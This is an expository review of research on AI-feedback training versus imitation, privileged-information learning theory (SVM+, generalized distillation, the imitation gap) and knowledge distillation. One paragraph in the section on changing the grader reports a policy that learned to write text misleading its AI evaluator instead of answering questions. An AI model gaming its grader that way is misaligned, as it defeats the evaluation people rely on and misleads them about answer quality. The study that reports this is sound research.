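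Sharma and colleagues then measured each policy on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an evaluator compares the policy's answer with an answer from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the policy wins. The evaluator was always the same model as the grader, which should have favoured the policies trained on that grader's preferences.

| Imitation stage | Preference stage | Result |
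|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5's answers, 10% of prompts | GPT-4's labels, 90% of prompts | Gains of more than 10 points in many cases |
| GPT-4's answers, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-4's labels, or better |
| GPT-4's answers, 10% of prompts | GPT-4's labels, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than imitating GPT-4 on all prompts |

The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The main exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less than the others from GPT-4's labels.

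Sharma and colleagues conclude that the improvement from AI feedback was "virtually entirely" due to the gap between a weak teacher and a strong grader. Their results show that imitating GPT-4 could replace the two-step recipe. They don't show how much of the gain depended on what GPT-4 knew, because every grader in the study was GPT-4 or Claude. Measuring that would have required another run in which a grader no better informed than the policy labelled the same pairs. Two methods can reach the same win rate for different reasons, so the success of imitation doesn't explain why the labels worked.

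### Demonstrations inside the preference pairs

The most important detail for attributing the gain is where the preference pairs came from. Normally the policy writes both answers, but here it wrote one and the teacher wrote the other, because Sharma and colleagues found that this produced better policies. This was fair for their purpose, which was to test AI feedback under the most favourable conditions, but it meant that the teacher's demonstrations also entered training through the preference data.

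The preference stage could carry far more of GPT-4's knowledge when GPT-4 was the teacher as well as the grader. The 90% share comes to about 41,000 labels, which at one bit each hold at most 5 kilobytes of that knowledge. The same pairs also contained 41,000 complete answers from the teacher, which held millions of bits. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4's knowledge could enter only through the labels.

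DPO can learn from those answers much as imitation does. If $\beta$ is small, the DPO loss weights every pair about equally, and its gradient is roughly

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the teacher always writes the winning answer $y_w$ and the current policy always writes the losing answer $y_l$. The second term then averages to zero, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of its own random samples moves it in no particular direction. That leaves the first term, which is the gradient of plain imitation. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove and test a more exact version, in which a penalty for moving away from the reference model remains. Their starting policy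 scored 12.7 on a later version of AlpacaEval. Continued imitation of the winning answers raised the score to 18.7 with one dataset and 35.8 with another, while DPO raised it to 19.0 and 37.6.

Sharma and colleagues used a small $\beta$ of 0.05, but the policy's answers came from before DPO began, so the approximation gets worse as training proceeds. Still, it helps explain the last row of the table. GPT-4 probably preferred its own answers to the policy's most of the time, since they were much better. If so, the preference stage was close to imitating GPT-4 on the remaining 90% of the prompts, and it makes sense that it did about as well as imitating GPT-4 on all of them. That result is weak evidence of what grades can do when the policy has only its own answers to learn from.

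The gain in the second row needs a different explanation, because the baseline policy had already imitated GPT-3.5 on every prompt. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4's judgment, for instance where it preferred the policy's answer to GPT-3.5's. But some may come from the contrast between the two answers, whoever labels them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, starting with a model that used about six bold section headings per answer. Imitating answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81, because the policy learned the direction of the difference and continued in that direction well past three. Similarly, a contrast between answers from GPT-3.5 and a weaker policy could push the policy past GPT-3.5.

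Geng and colleagues also measured how much a strong grader's labels added. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs in which one answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In the first run, they always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without looking at the text. This raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. In the second run, GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, and the average was 62.9. The two sets of labels agreed 80.5% of the time, and the results were similar on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2.

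For the average score, a rule based only on which model wrote the answer worked as well as GPT-4o's judgment of the answer itself, and the transfer gain from GPT-4o's labels was about zero. The policy may well still have learned something from the answers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was about as good as the policy overall but scored 63 on a mathematics benchmark where the policy scored 31. A similar run would have been useful in the 2024 experiment, because if always preferring GPT-3.5's answer had produced most of the ten-point gain, GPT-4's knowledge could not have been the main cause.

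Sharma and colleagues ran one check in which the policy learned only from its own text, so the teacher's answers could influence it only through the reward model. They fitted the reward model to the same preference pairs and trained Mistral 7B against it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers throughout training. The best of five settings gained 3.4 points, while DPO on the same pairs gained 14.4. This gap would make sense if most of the DPO gain came from the teacher's text. However, Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. The standard error of a single win rate is also about 1.7 points, so the 3.4-point gain may be partly luck.

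### A bandit with 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues built a small model to explain why imitation could beat preference training. It is a bandit with 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another copy is optimized against a reward model fit to 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, with each pair labeled correctly using the true reward. The optimal policy is calculated by reweighting the student's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta = 0.1$.

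The second copy improves on the original student but still performs worse than the copy that imitated the teacher. The labels are all correct, but the student almost never tries the best actions, so the labels can rarely reinforce them.

This result depends on how varied the student's choices are. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentile points, and reward rises by 0.02 per point. The reweighting then moves the curve up by $10^2 \times 0.02 / 0.1 = 20$ points, to the 60th percentile, well below the teacher. With a standard deviation of 15, it moves the curve up by 45 points, to the 85th percentile, above the teacher. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that preference training could overtake imitation if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile.

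The bandit is a good model of ordinary AI feedback, but it doesn't match the paper's experiment with language models very well. Both actions in each bandit pair come from the student, so the data contain few good ones, whereas half of the answers in the experiment came from the teacher. The bandit therefore can't explain why GPT-4's labels added nothing when GPT-4 was also the teacher.

Another of their experiments also counts against poor exploration as the full explanation. Llama 7B had gained little from GPT-4's labels, perhaps because its own answers were too weak to learn from. To find out, they trained Llama 7B on the pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made with Llama's. The win rates were as follows:

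| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Mistral's answers improved either policy's score by only 2.6 points, which is close to the noise. The choice of policy made a difference of more than 23 points with the same grader. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the underlying model limits how much a policy can gain from preference labels. That seems right for these two models, and it means that the number of points a grader's knowledge adds depends on the model being trained.

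The table is weaker evidence about exploration, though. If the pairs followed the usual design, GPT-3.5 wrote half of the answers in both datasets, so the swap changed only the other half, probably the losing answers in most cases. Pan and colleagues found that losing answers matter much less than winning ones. Scores on the newer AlpacaEval rose from 25.8 to 36.5 when they improved the winners and kept the worst answers as losers, but stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when they varied the losers and kept the best answers as winners.

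### Changing only the grader

A cleaner test of the grader's contribution changes only the grader and keeps the text the same, or at least has the policy write all of it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, did this with a policy that wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A grader compared the answers in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst became training pairs for DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test that GPT-4o scored out of ten, the policy scored 7.20 before DPO. It scored 7.40 after training with GPT-4o as the grader, and 7.60 with a specially trained 32-billion-parameter grader.

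The smaller model was a more useful grader than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was also the evaluator. It also scored higher on RewardBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the better of two answers when the right choice is known, with 92.7 to GPT-4o's 86.7. A grader's usefulness depends on its knowledge of the quality of answers, and a model's general strength is only a rough guide to that.

The small grader first learned from GPT-4o judgments that agreed with the known labels in the source datasets. It then trained on comparisons that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently. Its advantage over GPT-4o may therefore have come from those labels, some of which people provided. The final policies also differ by only 0.2 points on one test, with no error bars.

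Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, challenge the 2024 conclusion more strongly. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. It solved 50% of the problems in the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, while GPT-4o solved 42%. They then trained the policy with GPT-4o as the grader, which marked each answer only as correct or incorrect, without being given a solution. The policy's score rose to 67% and was still improving when they stopped training because of the grader's cost.

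Here GPT-4o was worse at the problems than the policy it was grading, and the DeepSeek model that had taught the policy was probably better still. The policy improved anyway, which suggests that AI feedback can help even when the grader is weaker than the original teacher. The policy is unlikely to have reached 67% by imitating GPT-4o, which got most of the problems wrong. But GPT-4o could check a proposed integral by differentiating it, which is much easier than finding the integral.

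Not all 17 points are necessarily an optimization gain, because GPT-4o may have been a better checker than a copy of the policy. Simonds and colleagues also had a model grade itself, but it was a different Qwen model with a lower starting score, so the two gains aren't comparable. The exam has only 20 problems, so 17 points is between three and four problems on average.

Changing the grader can also produce gains that aren't real. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used each grader to train the same policies by reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter grader that gave its score immediately agreed with the large model slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned first (87.8 against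 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But when the large model scored the resulting policies, those trained with the 14-billion-parameter grader had improved for a while and then got worse, while those trained with the smaller reasoning grader had kept improving.

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a high-scoring policy had learned to write text that misled the evaluator instead of answering the question. Its score rose without a matching improvement in its answers, so there was no real gain to attribute to either the grader or the training. Even before this problem became visible, agreement with a trusted model was a poor guide to a grader's value. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study of graders that score answers against written criteria, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that better judgments didn't always lead to better policies.

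### Imitation against online training

The 2024 experiment mainly used DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers that are then graded, has a better chance of beating imitation because the policy can build on its own improvements. In the bandit, the equivalent would be sampling new pairs after the student had moved from the 40th percentile to the 60th.

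The fairest comparison gives both training methods the same source of knowledge. *RLSR* (2025) does this with human-written answers. In one run, the policy imitated the answers directly. In the other, it wrote several answers of its own and earned more reward the closer they were in meaning to the human answer, as measured by a standard text-similarity score. The second method did better on tests of instruction following. Since both runs used the same human answers, the advantage came from how the policy learned from them. However, the reward was based on similarity to a reference answer, not on an AI grader's judgment.

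Comparisons with AI teachers have also favoured reinforcement learning, at least on some measures. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning scored higher on average than distillation from a 27-billion-parameter teacher on text, image and video tasks, for both sizes of policy. The order stayed the same when seven other models rescored the same answers.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports on a customer support task in which the teacher sometimes made things up. Policies trained by reinforcement learning did so less often than both the teacher and a policy that had imitated the teacher's conversations. The reward put most of its weight on factual precision, the teacher's main weakness. Imitating the teacher before reinforcement learning didn't clearly help. Reinforcement learning from the original model produced written answers more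 often than reinforcement learning after imitation, but was worse at matching the intent of the request. The paper suggests that imitation passes on the teacher's habits, which later training only partly removes.

Even DPO on fixed pairs can beat imitation of a strong model if the policy has already learned most of what imitation can teach. Geng and colleagues found that Tülu 3 gained more from DPO on pairs whose preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model than from imitating a 72-billion-parameter model. They note that Tülu 3 had already trained on answers from people and from GPT-4o, so further imitation may have had less to add. The policies in the 2024 experiment were pretrained models that had never learned to follow instructions, and they most needed good demonstrations.

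None of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison with current models and online training, using a strong model's grades in one run and the same model's answers in the other. They show that imitation isn't always the better choice, but not how often Sharma and colleagues' result would still hold.

### When the 2024 conclusion applies

The conclusion should carry over to settings like the original, where a small policy has had little fine-tuning, the grader can write much better answers than the policy, and the preference data are fixed in advance. A developer in such a setting should first try training the policy to imitate the grader's answers. This may even be cheaper, because a grader has to read two full answers to compare them, and writing one sometimes costs less.

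This finding shouldn't carry over when the grader can recognize good answers but can't write them, as with GPT-4o and the integrals. It also doesn't help a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying it to human feedback, too. People often write short or hurried answers but prefer long, careful ones, so a policy can learn things from their preferences that it wouldn't learn from their demonstrations.

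For cases in between, the bandit suggests a simple check before training. The developer can sample a dozen answers from the policy to each of several hundred questions and see how often the best of them beats the grader's own answer. If this almost never happens, the grader has little to select, and imitation will probably work better. If it happens often, the policy can already produce answers it would not learn by imitating the grader, and grading can make them more common.

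## The theory of learning with privileged information

A grader can know more than the policy without being a stronger model if it has been given the answer key. The policy then learns from grades based on the key but has to answer new questions without it. Machine learning theorists studied this situation well before language models became graders.

Vapnik and Vashist (2009) set out the framework in *A new learning paradigm*. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. They added privileged information $x^*$ about each training example, so that the data become triples:

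$$(x_1, x_1^*, y_1),\ \dots,\ (x_n, x_n^*, y_n).$$

The goal is still a rule $f(x)$ that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone, because $x^*$ is missing at test time. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give several examples in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. A learner that predicts the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand could also train on past patients' complications and later symptoms. A learner that classifies biopsy images could also train on pathologists' reports on those images.

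The elements correspond to AI feedback as follows:

| Theory | AI feedback |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input $x$ | The prompt |
| Privileged information $x^*$ | The reference answer, rubric or other knowledge that only the grader has |
| Label $y$ | The correct response, or the grade on a response |
| Teacher | The grader, with $x^*$ in view |
| Final rule $f(x)$ | The policy in use, with only the prompt |

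The theory matches AI feedback imperfectly because it assumes a fixed dataset, while a policy keeps writing new outputs for the grader to judge. The match is still close enough that *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces on-policy self-distillation back to Vapnik and Vashist.

### How SVM+ uses the extra information

The original method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, or SVM, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, an SVM looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ is at least 1 for every training example. This would put each example on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. Real data rarely allow it, so each example gets a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it may fall short:

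$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Slack is zero for an easy example and greater than 1 for an example on the wrong side of the boundary. The constant $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalised, and the first term favours a wide margin between the classes.

The slacks therefore measure how hard each example is, but the SVM has to work them out from the same data that it uses to find the boundary. SVM+ predicts them from the privileged information instead:

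$$\xi_i = w^*\cdot x_i^* + d.$$

Substituting this into the SVM's problem, and adding a penalty that keeps the slack function simple, gives the form in Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*:

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,d}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n (w^*\cdot x_i^*+d),$$

with the same two constraints as before. The algorithm fits the boundary and the slack function together. After training, the developer keeps $w$ and $b$ and throws the slack function away.

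Suppose a pathologist describes some biopsies as showing "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin". SVM+ can learn that images with this description tend to be hard to classify and allow all of them more slack, whereas an ordinary SVM would have to find a separate slack for each one. The SVM+ boundary therefore depends less on a few confusing images.

Here $x^*$ affects how much weight the learner gives to fitting an example, but does not provide an answer to copy. A grader with a reference solution could similarly notice that a training question is ambiguous, or that its official answer is wrong, and give that question less weight.

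### From a slow learning rate to a fast one

Learning theory bounds how far a trained rule's error can exceed the best achievable error. With $n$ training examples, this bound shrinks roughly like $1/n$ if some available rule fits all the training data. Otherwise, the standard bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Vapnik and Izmailov calculate that 320 examples at the fast rate give a guarantee of the same order as 100,000 at the slow one.

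They explain this by counting unknowns. With $N$ features, an SVM on separable data estimates $N$ weights from $n$ examples. On data that it can't separate, it also estimates $n$ slacks, so the unknowns always outnumber the examples. Vapnik and Vashist proved that the fast rate would return if an oracle supplied the slacks of the best rule. No real teacher knows these slacks, but if a simple function of $x^*$ can predict them, the learner can estimate that function's few parameters instead of the $n$ slacks.

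The guarantee for this more realistic case depends on the capacity of each set of functions, usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. One part of the error bound shrinks like $(h+h^*)/n$, where $h$ is the capacity of the decision rules and $h^*$ is that of the slack functions. The other part is the chance that the slack function allows an error on a new example. In standard situations, this chance approaches its best value only at the slow rate. A well-chosen $x^*$ can speed this up, but Vapnik and Izmailov offer only a "guess" that a good teacher can find one.

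Pechyony and Vapnik state the conditions more exactly. Some function of $x^*$ must reproduce the loss of the best decision rule on every possible example, and the joint problem of learning both functions must allow the fast rate. If no function of $x^*$ reproduces those losses, the learner may converge quickly to a worse rule. They also construct a problem where the conditions make a difference. The best rule errs in $25\%-2\varepsilon$ of cases, and a very different rule errs in $25\%+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the error rates are 23% and 26%, and an ordinary learner needs hundreds of examples to tell the rules apart reliably. With a suitable $x^*$, the learner achieves the fast rate.

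Part of this analysis was wrong. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the two separate capacities. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample in which both sets have capacity $d$ and the combination has $3d$. The paper also analyses a version of the method that uses $x^*$ to decide which training examples to ignore. Its worst-case guarantee can beat that of ordinary learning only if $h^*$ is at most about $2.25h$.

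This makes the theory less encouraging for AI feedback, because a worked solution is rich information and a grader that reads it can respond in a great many ways. The largest gains in theory come from much simpler information, such as a flag that marks bad questions. But Sharoni and Sabato's limit applies to worst-case guarantees for one method, so rich information may still help in practice.

### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

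Vapnik and Izmailov describe two ways for a teacher to speed up learning, one of which they call similarity control. SVM+ is an example. An SVM can be written so that it depends on the training inputs only through their pairwise similarities $K(x_i,x_j)$. SVM+ adds a second set of similarities, $K^*(x_i^*,x_j^*)$, between the teacher's descriptions. If two biopsy images look quite different but have nearly identical reports, SVM+ will give them related slacks. The final rule compares a new image with the training images only through $K$, so it needs no report for the new image.

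Their other mechanism, knowledge transfer, is closer to teaching the content of $x^*$:

1. Train a rule that predicts $y$ from $x^*$.
2. Break this rule into a small number of pieces, each a simple function $g_k(x^*)$.
3. For each piece, train a function $\varphi_k(x)$ that predicts its value from the ordinary input.
4. Build the final rule from the functions $\varphi_k(x)$.

They tried a version of this on aerial video, where the task was to detect targets with a wide-angle, low-resolution camera. Footage from a high-resolution camera was available only for training. The ordinary input had 15 features and the privileged input had 116. They trained a separate function to predict each privileged feature from the 15 ordinary ones. With 192 training examples, the largest number they tried, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between the two cameras. The error rate was still about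 twice that of a classifier with the high-resolution features.

What the learner recovers in step 3 is a conditional average:

$$\varphi_k(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_k(x^*)\mid x\big].$$

If $x$ determines $x^*$, the average equals the piece itself and the student can eventually recover all of it. This is roughly true of the biopsies, because the pathologist wrote the report from the image. The best rule for reports therefore can't beat the best possible rule for images, as Vapnik and Izmailov point out in a footnote. The report can only help the learner find a good rule with fewer examples. A worked solution to a calculus problem also follows from the problem. Complications during surgery are different, because nobody could have worked them out from the patient's condition the day before.

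### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) gave the idea its most widely used form in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. Their algorithm, generalized distillation, works with any kind of classifier:

1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y_i$ from $x_i^*$.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels, $s_i=\sigma\big(f_t(x_i^*)/T\big)$. Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and $T$ is a temperature.
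3. Train a student $f_s$ on $x_i$ alone, with a loss that mixes the true labels and the soft ones:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. If the teacher gives "cancer" a score of 2 and "healthy" a score of 0, its probabilities are 88% and 12% at $T=1$, and 62% and 38% at $T=4$. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect soft labels to speed up learning because each one carries more information than a class name. Soft labels can also help simply by discouraging overconfidence.

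They tested the algorithm on four artificial problems with 50 features and 200 training examples. The last column below, which follows from how they generated the data, gives the accuracy of an ideal predictor that knows the whole set-up but sees only $x$.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student without teacher | Distilled student | Ideal from $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% | about 96% |
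| The three features that matter, the same three every time | 98% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| The features without the noise that obscures them in $x$ | 90% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| The three features that matter, a different three each time | 96% | 55% | 56% | under 60% |

The teacher did well on all four problems, so its accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the student will gain. Distillation helped a lot when the student could learn to compute the teacher's information from $x$. For instance, the student can learn which three features matter if they are always the same, but not if they change at random from one example to the next. With the noisy features, the student can't remove the noise because it is independent of the teacher's information. The difference between 68% and 70% was not statistically significant.

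Even the successes were limited. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the experiment with exact distances and more data. With 200 examples, the distilled student led by 95% to 87%. The lead fell to one point at 1,000 examples and disappeared at 2,000, as expected if the teacher's information only speeds up learning.

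They also repeated an experiment on handwritten digits in which the teacher saw full-size images and the student saw shrunken ones. The original study had stopped after 50 passes through the data. With longer training, the student without a teacher caught up. For another method, in which one part of a network sees $x^*$ and shares its internal features with a part that doesn't, they replaced $x^*$ with zeros. The results didn't change, so the gain had come from the network's design and not from the privileged information. (Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, likewise find that language models can improve without the correct reference.)

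Provodin and colleagues then tried both methods on four real datasets and found no benefit on any. One task was to predict purchases from an online shop, where $x^*$ recorded whether the customer had clicked on the item or put it in the cart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the teacher scored 73.2, the student without a teacher 63.1, and the distilled student 62.9. The experiments used small networks and fairly plentiful data, so they don't rule out gains elsewhere. But a developer who knows only that $x^*$ makes the grader better has no reason yet to expect a better policy.

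### The imitation gap

When the teacher acts on facts that the student can't infer, more training won't close the gap between them. A student that imitates such a teacher perfectly, as far as its own input allows, learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything that might be true:

$$\pi_S(a\mid x)=\sum_{x^*}p(x^*\mid x)\,\pi_T(a\mid x,x^*).$$

Here $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an action $a$. This average is fine for a classifier, because it is the correct probability of each label given $x$, but a policy that acts on it can perform badly. The loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

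Suppose a robot must deliver each parcel to room A or room B. The teacher can read the delivery slip, but the student can't. The parcels all look the same, and 60% of them belong in room A. The robot can go straight to either room, or it can ask at the front desk first and deliver to the correct room a little late. An on-time delivery to the correct room scores 1, a late one scores 0.8, and a delivery to the wrong room scores 0.

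The teacher always goes straight to the correct room. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the student's probabilities of going straight to each room, its imitation loss in bits is

$$-0.6\log_2 q_A-0.4\log_2 q_B.$$

The loss is lowest at $q_A=0.6$ and $q_B=0.4$, which leaves no probability for asking. This minimum loss is 0.97 bits, equal to the information on the slip that the student lacks, so more data won't reduce it.

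| Behaviour | Reward for A parcels | Reward for B parcels | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher reads the slip | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Student imitates: A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Student always goes to A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Student always asks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The imitator does worse than a student that always goes to room A, and much worse than one that asks. The imitator never learns to ask because its teacher never needed to ask.

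Training on reward instead maximizes

$$0.6\,q_A+0.4\,q_B+0.8\,q_{\text{ask}},$$

and the best choice is to ask every time. The grader still needs the slip to tell correct deliveries from wrong ones, so both methods use the same privileged information. Imitation averages the teacher's actions over the hidden states, whereas reward averages the results of the student's own actions. An action that is never the best one for somebody who knows the answer can still be the best one for somebody who doesn't.

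Some distillation methods measure the mismatch in the opposite direction, from the student to the teacher, which produces a different kind of average, but the robot still rarely asks. If the teacher gives 98% probability to the correct room and 1% to each of the other actions, the best student under this measure asks about 4% of the time.

Reward can lead the student to ask only if the student sometimes tries asking and the grader gives credit for it. After perfect imitation, the student would never try. If the grader only compared the student's first move with the teacher's, asking would earn nothing, and the student would learn to take every parcel to room A.

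A language model that doesn't know an answer may need to check a source, ask the user a question or admit ignorance. A teacher with the answer key doesn't need to do any of these. Rewards can teach a model when to admit ignorance, as they did in Yue and Vance's trivia experiments.

### Remedies from robotics

Roboticists often face this problem because a simulator can provide information that a real robot's sensors can't measure directly, such as the friction of the ground. One common remedy is to give the student a record of its recent movements and sensor readings, from which it can recover much of the hidden state. For example, a legged robot that has just slipped can infer that the ground is slippery. Other methods combine imitation with reward and rely less on the teacher where the student can't reproduce the teacher's choices. Some methods restrict the teacher to behaviour that the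 student could follow. Others show the hidden state only to a network that estimates future reward during training, while the policy itself learns from ordinary observations.

None of these remedies gives the finished robot access to the hidden state. Once training is over, its action $a$ depends only on its input $x$, its weights $\theta$ and chance. For a new situation with hidden facts $x^*$, this means that

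$$I(a;x^*\mid x,\theta)=0.$$

The weights may still hold a lot that came from privileged information in training. If the delivery slips show that room A has closed for good, the robot can store that fact and use it for every later parcel. If parcels for room B are heavier, it can learn to weigh parcels to tell where they go. But it can't store the destination of a parcel it hasn't seen yet, and if all parcels feel alike, it can't infer the destination either. Privileged information can help at deployment only through what the student can recover from its own input or store in its weights.

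## What distillation transfers besides knowledge

Provodin and colleagues' test with zeros showed that a method can seem to benefit from extra knowledge when the gain comes from elsewhere. The same can happen in ordinary distillation, where teacher and student see the same input. A teacher's probabilities can keep a student from becoming overconfident or reduce the influence of confusing examples. They can also pass on preferences that nobody meant to teach.

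### Softened labels and the missing digit

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the label "BMW" doesn't include this information.

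These probabilities are usually too small to affect training. Suppose the teacher's raw scores, called logits, are 10 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −3 for carrot. The softmax function turns them into a probability of 0.03% for the truck and 0.0002% for the carrot. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 first raises these to 16% and 6%, and leaves 78% for the BMW. The loss mixes true and soft labels, as in generalized distillation, but softens the student's outputs too. In the same notation, with $v$ for the teacher's logits, $z$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, it is

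$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(z)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\ell\big(\sigma(v/T),\sigma(z/T)\big),$$

where the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. When $T$ is very large, the second term amounts to matching the logits themselves, so the carrot's score counts as much as the BMW's.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. But the small network had no other protection against memorizing its training data, so some of the improvement may have come from the targets being soft rather than from their content.

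Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after they raised a single number that controls how readily it answers "3" to any image. They chose that number using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should, but changing one number can't give a network knowledge of what a 3 looks like. The student must have learned that from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

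### Teachers with nothing extra to teach

A student can improve by learning from a teacher that knows no more than it does. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to match the first one's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the students did better than their teachers.

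They then tried two reduced versions of the method. In one, the student learned from the true labels, and the teacher's confidence only set how much each example counted. In the other, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, but the probabilities for every answer below the top one were shuffled, so it couldn't learn that maples resemble oaks. The table gives error rates in percent.

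| Network | Teacher | Full distillation | Shuffled probabilities | Example weighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |
| Average | 17.49 | 16.50 | 17.11 | 17.39 |

Full distillation removed about 1.0 point of error on average, while the version with shuffled probabilities removed 0.4 and example weighting alone removed 0.1. Example weighting therefore explains little here, and more than half of the gain depended on which wrong answers the teacher gave higher probabilities. This split is rough, because repeating full distillation with a new random seed changed the smallest network's error from 16.95 to 17.61. The teacher had learned which answers are similar from the same photographs that the student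 saw, so no outside knowledge came in, and the gain is closer to better optimization than to a transfer of knowledge.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, used teachers that were worse than their students, and even a teacher that wasn't a network at all. These are their results on CIFAR-100 for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier that also learned from the true labels in every run:

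| Source of the soft targets | Student's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.38% | – |
| A fully trained larger network | 71.05% | 2.67 |
| The same larger network after one pass through the data, 15% accurate | 70.65% | 2.27 |
| An earlier copy of the student | 70.96% | 2.58 |
| Handmade probabilities | 70.88% | 2.50 |
| Label smoothing | 69.32% | 0.94 |

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by mixing the true label $y$ with a little probability for every class. The resulting target is $(1-\alpha)y+\alpha u$, where $u$ is the same for all classes. Distillation at a temperature of 1 has the same form, with the teacher's probabilities in place of $u$. Yuan and colleagues therefore see distillation as a kind of regularization, which helps a network generalize by limiting how closely it fits its training data.

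The handmade probabilities are the best evidence for this view. They assign 99% to the correct class and split the rest equally among the others, and a high temperature then softens them. They contain no information beyond the labels, yet they produced 94% of the real teacher's gain. The teacher with 15% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Its accuracy is well above the 1% expected from guessing, and a network that is usually wrong may still have learned which classes look alike, such as maples and oaks.

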